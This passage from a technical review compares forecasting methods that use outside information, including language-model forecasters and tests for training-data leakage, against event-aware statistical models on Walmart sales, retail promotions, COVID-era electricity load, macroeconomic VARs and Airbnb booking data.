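| Holidays (10) | 31.3% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| Large sales (3) | 14.6% | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| Stable periods (2) | 7.91% | 8.85% | 7.91% |

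When the researchers forced ReasonCast to adjust its forecasts in the stable weeks, its error rose from 7.91% to 9.59%. Planners' small manual adjustments also make forecasts less accurate.

The text may not have caused the whole increase. Training Chronos-2 small on the same sales data, without a language model, also raised its error in stable weeks, to 8.85% in one version and 9.57% in another. Skip avoids both problems because it restores the original model.

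The test also gives little evidence of how well the language model chooses when to adjust the forecast. The model was allowed to skip adjustments only in the two stable weeks, and it skipped them throughout both. A fixed rule to adjust only for holidays and large sales would have given the same result. Smaller events, such as a rival's price cut, are harder to decide on, and the test has no separate weeks for them.

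### Testing whether the text itself matters

A system with a language model may forecast better because of what the articles contain, or only because it has more parts to train. In *Unlocking the Value of Text*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the articles to tell these explanations apart. Their system, VoT, has one branch that forecasts from numbers and another in which a language model reasons over reports and news. The second branch also receives a corrected explanation of the model's error in the most similar past case.

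The researchers ran VoT with real text and then with random text in its place. Real text gave a 27.5% lower MSE on the energy data and a 12.8% lower MSE on a dataset of social statistics. Text that only described the series' own statistics did better than random text but worse than real reports, so the content of the reports matters.

However, the 27.5% overstates how much the reports add, because random text can make forecasts worse than no text would. VoT's overall MSE on the energy data is 0.222. If the replacement test started from the same figure, random text gave an MSE of about 0.306, much worse than the 0.250 of a numerical model with no text. A fairer test compares VoT with a version that lacks the news branch. The paper gives two errors for that version, 0.232 in the text and 0.243 in a table, so the news branch reduces the error by either 4% or 9%.

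The same discrepancy affects a second result. VoT's error was 0.238 without the corrected explanations from past cases. The researchers conclude that unguided reasoning can be worse than none, but this is true only if the error without the news branch is 0.232.

Yang and colleagues inverted every field in ReasonCast's forms, so that a predicted rise became a fall. The error increased in 13 of the 15 weeks, by a median of 0.76 percentage points and by 25 points in the worst week. The numerical model's forecasts clearly depend on the text, so a false report can seriously damage them.

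In a similar check, LEAF gave language models mixtures of articles in which a chosen share pointed in the direction the series later took. The error fell almost linearly as that share rose. LEAF used the known outcome to pick the articles, so the check measures how strongly the models respond to news and does not show whether real news would have helped.

In LEAF's ordinary tests, adding events improved the better commercial models' trend forecasts by 30% and their forecasts of event probabilities by 25%. When predicting exact future values, most of the 16 language models only matched pretrained numerical networks that received no text.

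A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a forecast is sound. LEAF's experts agreed with the language model in 90% of cases about whether an event was good or bad news for the target, but accepted its explanation of why the event would affect the target in only 17%. In *TFRBench* (2026), Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues found that fluent but inconsistent reasoning made forecasts of financial series worse.

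### When the training data contain the outcome

A language model's training text may already describe the events it is tested on, so Fesenko and colleagues tested their model only on later cyber incidents. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training data end later than that may reproduce the reported outcome, so a clean test uses only questions settled after the training data end.

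The effect can be large. LEAF found that language models predicted share price trends 147% better on average for dates from January 2023 to June 2024, which their training data covered, than for later dates. Part of that difference could be because markets may have been easier to predict in the earlier period.

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested directly whether language models remember past outcomes. The models were given only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They were compared with models trained only on text from before each date, which could not contain the answer. Some of these comparison models still reached an AUC of 0.64, because growth tends to be strong or weak for years at a time, so scoring above chance does not prove memory. But six of the seven ordinary models scored significantly higher than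 the comparison model.

It is harder to establish whether this memory improves an actual forecast. When the researchers used the models to estimate current growth from US Federal Reserve statements, the ordinary models' RMSE was a few percent lower. But with 50 quarters of data, their test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 9% to 13%.

Limiting the search to old articles does not remove what the model learned in training, and it doesn't always keep later information out of the articles. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) notes that publishers edit web pages after the date they carry, and that search tools can insert live data. Its researchers excluded news feeds and the open web, and tested only models whose training data ended before the test period. An article published even a day too late can also reveal the outcome. *A Review of Large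 Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) gives the example "TSLA tumbled after the announcement", which contains the price movement the model is supposed to predict.

By this standard, the systems in this section differ a great deal.

| Test | Language model | Period forecast | After the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From News to Forecast*, electricity and exchange rates | GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 | Up to 2022 | No |
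| Liu and colleagues, the same two datasets | DeepSeek V3.2 | Up to 2022 | No |
| VoT | Several reasoning models | Mostly from a benchmark published in 2024 | Probably not |
| SEER, memory and SSD prices | Claude and Gemini models from 2026 | From May 2025 | Doubtful |
| SEER, weather, electricity and shares | The same | February to July 2026 | Probably |
| ReasonCast, Alibaba sales | Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025 | November 2025 to May 2026 | Yes |

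In the 2024 system, GPT-4 Turbo only selected articles, but its training text runs into 2023. If that text included accounts of Sydney's lockdowns, the model could favour the articles that turned out to matter. VoT's replacement test has a related weakness, because real articles contain names and dates that could prompt the model to reproduce an outcome from memory, while random text contains none.

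Two other projects used future values on purpose. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the future values and had it write the reasoning used to train TimeOmni-o1. In TFRBench, the reference explanations draw on events from the forecast period, and the software revises them until they produce a forecast that beats a naïve one. Both are reasonable ways to produce teaching material. But although giving models TFRBench's explanations raised their accuracy from 40% to 57% on average, that gain is not an estimate of forecasting skill, because the explanations contain information from the forecast period.

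The evidence for SEER is mixed because its price tests may overlap with the model's training data. They start in May 2025, whereas LEAF, which tests models only on dates after their training data, starts in October 2025 for models of a similar generation. SEER improved on Claude without news by an average of 28% on the four price tasks, compared with 9% on weather, electricity and shares. Component prices were also unusually sensitive to news in that period, so the larger gain on prices doesn't prove that the model remembered the surge. Repeating the price test on months after the model's release would help to settle the question.

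## Event-aware and history-only forecasts compared through real disruptions

A language model's training text may include the outcomes it is tested on. Simpler event-aware models that use calendar flags or traveller counts avoid this problem, so they can give cleaner evidence, provided their inputs contain only what a forecaster had at the time.

How much a forecaster can learn from each test depends on whether the signal was available at the forecast origin and whether a similar event had happened before, so that a model could estimate its effect. It also depends on how long a model without the signal took to catch up, and whether the outside input still helped after that.

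### Special days at Walmart

Recurring events are the easiest case. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast four weeks of daily sales for 3,049 products at ten US Walmart stores. The sales data began in January 2011, and the test period, from 23 May to 19 June 2016, included Memorial Day, the basketball finals and part of Ramadan.

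Teams also received prices, a calendar of special events, and the days when each state allowed purchases under SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. The score was a squared-error version of the MASE, with each series weighted by its revenue and lower scores being better.

The organisers ran 24 standard methods as benchmarks, including versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA with and without event inputs. All four versions forecast Walmart's total sales and then split the total among products according to their shares of the previous 28 days' sales. The event-aware versions received the number of states with a SNAP day and a flag for special events, but not prices, so this comparison does not show whether price data would have helped. The last column of the table shows another benchmark, which applied history-only smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results.

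| Sales forecast | Smoothing | Smoothing with events | ARIMA | ARIMA with events | Smoothing, product by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.615 | 0.374 | 0.426 |
| By product category | 0.530 | 0.438 | 0.656 | 0.459 | 0.478 |
| By store | 0.664 | 0.627 | 0.753 | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| One product in one store | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.720 | 0.679 | 0.796 | 0.691 | 0.671 |

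Two simple calendar inputs cut the error for total sales by 26% with smoothing and by 39% with ARIMA. The average gains over all levels of aggregation were 6% and 13%, and there was no gain for single products in single stores, where daily sales are mostly noise. The method also spreads a SNAP day's extra sales over every product, including hobby goods, although SNAP pays only for food.

History-only smoothing applied product by product was the best benchmark overall. It beat the event-aware smoothing at nine of the twelve levels, losing only for total, state and category sales. The organisers did not run a product-by-product version with event inputs, so these benchmarks don't measure how much the inputs would have added to the strongest one.

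The winning team scored 0.520, which is 22% below that benchmark. It averaged many models built with LightGBM, a program that fits a long sequence of small decision trees, and gave them prices, promotions and special events along with past sales. All five prize winners used outside inputs, but they also trained on thousands of products at once, so their results don't show how much of their lead came from the inputs and how much from the larger training set. The runner-up, which scored 0.528, comes closest to separating the two. Its trees received calendar and price information but no past sales, and a network that used only the sales history then adjusted the overall level of the forecasts.

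The main weakness of this evidence is that the final test had a single forecast origin. "All sales" is also one series, so the 26% gain there was measured on only 28 numbers. A later paper, *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022), still lists explanatory variables and special days among the critical practices, but notes that simple statistical methods may be competitive on the most detailed series.

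A history-only model can't adjust to events like these in time, because a holiday is over by the time its effect shows up in the data. A model with a yearly pattern could learn the effect of Memorial Day, but it would predict the effect of Ramadan poorly, because Ramadan begins about eleven days earlier each year.

### Retail promotions and the weeks after them

A promotion lasts longer than a holiday, and sales dip after it ends. Hewage, Perera and Bandara (2025), in *Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail*, scored forecasts separately for normal weeks, promotion weeks and the weeks just after. They used 156 weeks of sales of 55 products in 75 US stores and kept the last 26 weeks for testing. Cereals sold about 42 units a week normally, 103 during promotions and 38 afterwards.

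The table gives the MASE for five of their models, and the values are best compared within a column. The base-lift method, which many retailers use, removes promotion effects from the history, applies exponential smoothing, and then adds the product's average uplift or subtracts its average dip. The LightGBM decision trees use each week's discounts, displays and advertising as inputs, and one version also uses a label for the phase.

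| Model | Normal weeks | Promotion | After promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Exponential smoothing with phase label | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Base-lift | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Trees without phase label | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Trees with phase label | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

During promotions, the label cut the error of exponential smoothing by 27%, and the trees halved it. The first column shows a more surprising result. Base-lift applies the same smoothing method to a cleaned history, and its error in weeks without a promotion was 38% lower. Past promotions had been distorting the ordinary forecasts, which is the problem Loki's first step is meant to solve.

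History-only smoothing did badly after a promotion because it carried the high sales forward. With baseline sales set to 100, actual sales in the weeks after a promotion averaged about 76, while smoothing forecast 137. The tree models forecast 99 without a label for the promotion phase and 77 with it.

That last number is too good, however, because Hewage and colleagues chose the "after" weeks by comparing each week's actual sales with the baseline, before splitting off the test period. In the test, the trees therefore had a label showing that sales had come in low. The choice of weeks also favors every method that forecasts a dip, since it leaves out weeks when sales held up after a promotion. A retailer could instead flag the first two weeks after each promotion, which are known in advance, but would probably get a smaller gain.

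The trees without the label avoid the direct leak, and their error after promotions was still about half that of smoothing (0.41 against 0.84). Part of this gap may come from more recent data. The trees use sales from the previous three weeks, so if the test supplied actual sales throughout, they had an advantage over any method that forecast all 26 weeks from one origin.

Using a more complex model did not by itself improve the forecasts. The neural networks DeepAR and WaveNet received the same inputs as the trees but had errors above 1.1 during promotions, although Hewage and colleagues left all models at their default settings.

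### French electricity under lockdown

In March 2020, forecasting models had no past lockdown to learn from. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested several ways to deal with this problem at the French power company EDF. They started with an additive model, a regression that uses smooth curves instead of straight lines. Its inputs were temperature, the calendar, and the load one day and one week earlier. None of these inputs describes a lockdown, though the model is not strictly history-only because it uses temperature and the calendar.

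They trained it on data up to August 2019 and compared several versions by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a share of the actual load.

| Version | Information about the lockdown | 1 Sept – 15 March | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive | None | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive | Start date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
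| Fixed, adjusted with Italian data | Italian load | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Refitted on French lockdown data | Start date | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Refitted on Italian, then French data | Start date and Italian load | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |

In the adaptive versions, each effect in the model has a multiplier that can drift, and a Kalman filter updates the multipliers after every observation. The version with the start date works like West and Harrison's intervention, raising the uncertainty of the multipliers once, on the day the lockdown begins. It doesn't assume that demand will fall, or by how much. Adding the date cut the error by 25% in the first month and by 14% in the following weeks.

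Italy's lockdown began on 9 March, a week before the French one. Obst and colleagues measured how the coefficients of a similar Italian model were changing, scaled the changes to French consumption and added them to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the adjusted model had an RMSE of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model and 2,674 for the adaptive model with the start date. The Italian data helped most when there were almost no French lockdown data.

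Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the fixed model's error was almost twice as large with the Italian adjustment as without it. Refitting the model on French data as they arrived removed this extra error. By then, starting from the Italian coefficients neither helped nor hurt the refitted model much.

Every day's load curve under lockdown looked like a Saturday's, so the researchers also made a crude judgement and added a version that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, it performed poorly, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But it forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, and including it in a weighted average of all the versions lowered the average's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the second period, including it raised the average's error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

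These figures are somewhat better than the forecasts would have achieved in real time. All versions used observed temperatures instead of forecasts, which should affect them about equally. The Saturday version also benefited from hindsight, since the idea came from load curves recorded during the lockdown. A forecaster on 16 March might have thought of it, or might have chosen Sunday.

### Mobility data in New York

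Mobility data record how much people move about, often from the locations of their phones. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) describes them as a stand-in for the number of people in a building or a city, and says that varied data of this kind are hard to obtain. Unlike a lockdown flag, mobility data show how much people changed their behaviour, and the values keep changing as restrictions ease.

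Mobility figures also had almost no history in early 2020. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) uses figures that begin in February 2020 and fills all earlier dates with zeros. Zero is a reasonable value because the figures measure the change from a normal period, but the mobility coefficient then has to come from the first weeks of the pandemic.

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, kept the old model and fitted only a small correction. In simplified form,

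$$\hat{y}_t = \hat{y}^{\text{old}}_t + a + b\,m_{t-1}$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is the previous day's mobility, and the constants $a$ and $b$ come from the old model's errors since the pandemic began. They forecast New York City's hourly load a day ahead with three kinds of model and tried the same correction with electricity prices and with confirmed cases. The table gives the MAPE.

| | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
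|---|---|---|---|
| Before 21 March 2020 | 3.10% | 2.84% | 4.54% |
| Lockdown, 21 March – 30 June | 8.63% | 8.20% | 10.79% |
| Lockdown, refitted with new data | 8.73% | 8.20% | 10.69% |
| With prices | 6.22% | 6.58% | 7.27% |
| With case counts | 7.34% | 8.93% | 6.88% |
| With mobility | 5.25% | 6.15% | 6.84% |

Refitting did not help, presumably because a few new weeks had little weight next to the older data. Mobility lowered the error by 25% to 39% and was the best of the three inputs for every model, though only narrowly for the support vector machine. Even with mobility, the error was still well above its normal level.

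It is less clear how much of the gain comes from mobility. The constant $a$ is an intercept correction, so if demand had been 10% below the old forecasts every day, $a$ alone would have fixed the error and any input would have seemed to help. The gains from using prices, which have no obvious direct link to how many people stay at home, fit that explanation. Testing a version with $a$ and no outside input would settle the question, but the comparison does not include one. The correction also assumes that each day's mobility figure is available in time for the next day's forecast.

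The two electricity studies leave a bigger gap, since the French one tests strong adaptive models without mobility data and the New York one uses mobility data without an adaptive model. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) trains one network on several regions in the United States and Europe to make up for the short record, and reports a more than threefold improvement on conventional methods. The gain over a model that adapts daily would surely be smaller, because adaptation removed so much of the error in the French study.

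### Economic models after March 2020

US unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April. No earlier monthly rise came close, so a few months this extreme could badly distort the coefficients of a model fitted to decades of ordinary data.

Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri gave an influential answer in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (2022). They kept the usual equations and let the size of the shocks change on a known date:

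$$y_t = c + B\,y_{t-1} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

The scale $s_t$ is 1 until February 2020. It has a separate estimated value in each of the next three months, then shrinks back towards 1 at a steady rate. The model uses the date of the event but no information about its direction.

In estimation, a month with scale $s_t$ gets $1/s_t^2$ of the weight of an ordinary month, so a month with a scale of 10 gets a hundredth. The scale also widens the forecast interval. If the latest scale is 4 and its excess over 1 shrinks by a fifth each month, next month's scale is $1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.4$, and the one-month interval is 3.4 times as wide as in an ordinary month.

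Lenza and Primiceri concluded that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but is inappropriate for forecasting, because it vastly understates the uncertainty.

In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2021), Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song left the crisis months out of the estimation and otherwise changed nothing. Their model forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but afterwards did about as well as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. That result concerns point forecasts over a handful of quarters, so it doesn't contradict the warning about intervals. Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens used a model that allows for both one-off outliers and lasting changes in volatility, without requiring a date for the pandemic. They found its forecast distributions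 much less sensitive to the extreme months than those of standard models.

Serena Ng used outside data more directly in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19* (2021). She used pandemic indicators to remove the virus's effect from the economic series before estimating anything else. This step, similar to Loki's cleaning step, protects the estimates, but a forecaster who wants to add the pandemic's effect back into next month's figure would first have to forecast the indicators.

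Most of this work uses the event to adjust weights and intervals, and hardly any tries to predict the average path from a lockdown variable. That caution is somewhat justified, because indicators for 2020 made Castle and colleagues' forecasts of UK GDP far worse.

### Booking lead times at Airbnb

A term that shifts the average can work when the change lasts. In *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, Katz (2026), a forecaster at Airbnb, studied how far ahead the company's customers book. Airbnb records the share of bookings in ten groups by lead time, from the same month to nine or more months ahead. In March 2020, the share of bookings with short lead times began to rise.

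Shares must add up to 100%, which separate ARIMA models for each group would not guarantee. Katz's model converts the shares to logarithms of ratios, applies autoregressive and moving average terms to those, and converts the forecasts back to shares. Its forecast intervals come from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of shares that sum to one.

He compared three versions. The first has no term for the pandemic. The second has a fixed step, so the whole shift arrives in March 2020. The third multiplies the shift by a weight that climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, roughly

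$$w_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(t-\tau)}}$$

where $\tau$ is the midpoint and $\kappa$ the speed, both estimated from the data. With $\kappa = 1$, 12% of the shift has arrived two months before the midpoint and 88% two months after it.

Katz refitted the models at seven monthly origins from July 2020 to January 2021 in each of four world regions, for a total of 28 origins. The error in the table is a distance based on the ratios between shares. The lower rows give the percentage of actual shares that fell inside the 80% intervals.

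| | No break term | Fixed step | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, 1 month ahead (28 forecasts) | 1.209 | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| Error, 3 months ahead (20) | 1.196 | 0.910 | 0.947 |
| Error, 6 months ahead (8) | 1.067 | 0.664 | 0.768 |
| Inside the interval, 1 month ahead | 53.6% | 66.1% | 79.6% |
| Inside the interval, 3 months ahead | 39.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Inside the interval, 6 months ahead | 43.8% | 56.3% | 75.0% |

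Adding either break term cut the one-month-ahead error by about a quarter. The model without a break term had four to ten months of pandemic data at these forecast origins and had still not adjusted, as expected of a model that returns to its old mean.

The fixed step and the gradual change give similar point forecasts, though the step does better at longer horizons because most of the shift has happened by then. Their intervals differ a lot. Katz attributes this to the step modelling a change still in progress as complete, which makes its intervals too narrow. The gradual version's intervals include uncertainty about the timing and speed of the change.

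His second test, on the length of stays in three regions, shows where the S-curve fails. It uses 21 forecast origins over the same months. Stays of 28 nights or more jumped in mid-2020 and later fell part of the way back, but the S-curve can only rise. The one-month error was 0.341 without a break term, 0.247 with the S-curve and 0.212 with the fixed step. In Latin America, where the reversal was sharpest, the S-curve (0.268) did no better than no break term (0.265). Both break terms gave intervals with coverage close to the intended 80%.

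Adding a break term did not make up for having too many coefficients either. When Katz let each lead-time group's past values affect every other group, which added 144 coefficients, the one-month error rose to 1.461, higher than that of the simple model that ignored the pandemic.

The 28 forecasts cover four regions over the same seven months of one event, so they are far from independent. The test also starts in July, when the data already included the first four months of the shift. It therefore measures how well a break term describes a change that is under way.

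### The answers side by side

In the table, a model has caught up when its error is back near its level before the event.

| Test | Signal available in time? | Similar event before? | How long to catch up without the signal? | Did the signal help after that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special days at Walmart | Yes, from the calendar | Yes, over five years | Never, because each event ends too soon | Yes, at each new event, but not for single products |
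| Retail promotions | Yes for promotions, but the label for the weeks after them used actual sales | Yes, many | Not during the event, and forecasts were too high afterwards | Yes, in the weeks after a promotion |
| French electricity | Yes for the start date, and Italian data came a week ahead | Only in Italy | Over a month for the adaptive model, whose error was still 50% above normal in the second period | The start date helped a little, and the Italian adjustment did harm |
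| New York electricity | Yes, if mobility data arrived within a day | No | Refitted models had not caught up after three months | Yes, until the test ended in June, though without an adaptive rival |
| US economic models | The date was known, but not the size of the shock | No | About one quarter for point forecasts, with the crisis months left out of the estimation | Yes, mainly for the width of intervals |
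| Airbnb lead times | The date was known, and four months of the shift were in the data | No | Not within ten months | Yes, with errors about a quarter lower and better intervals |
| Airbnb stay lengths | As for lead times | No | Not within ten months | Yes, and the fixed step helped most |
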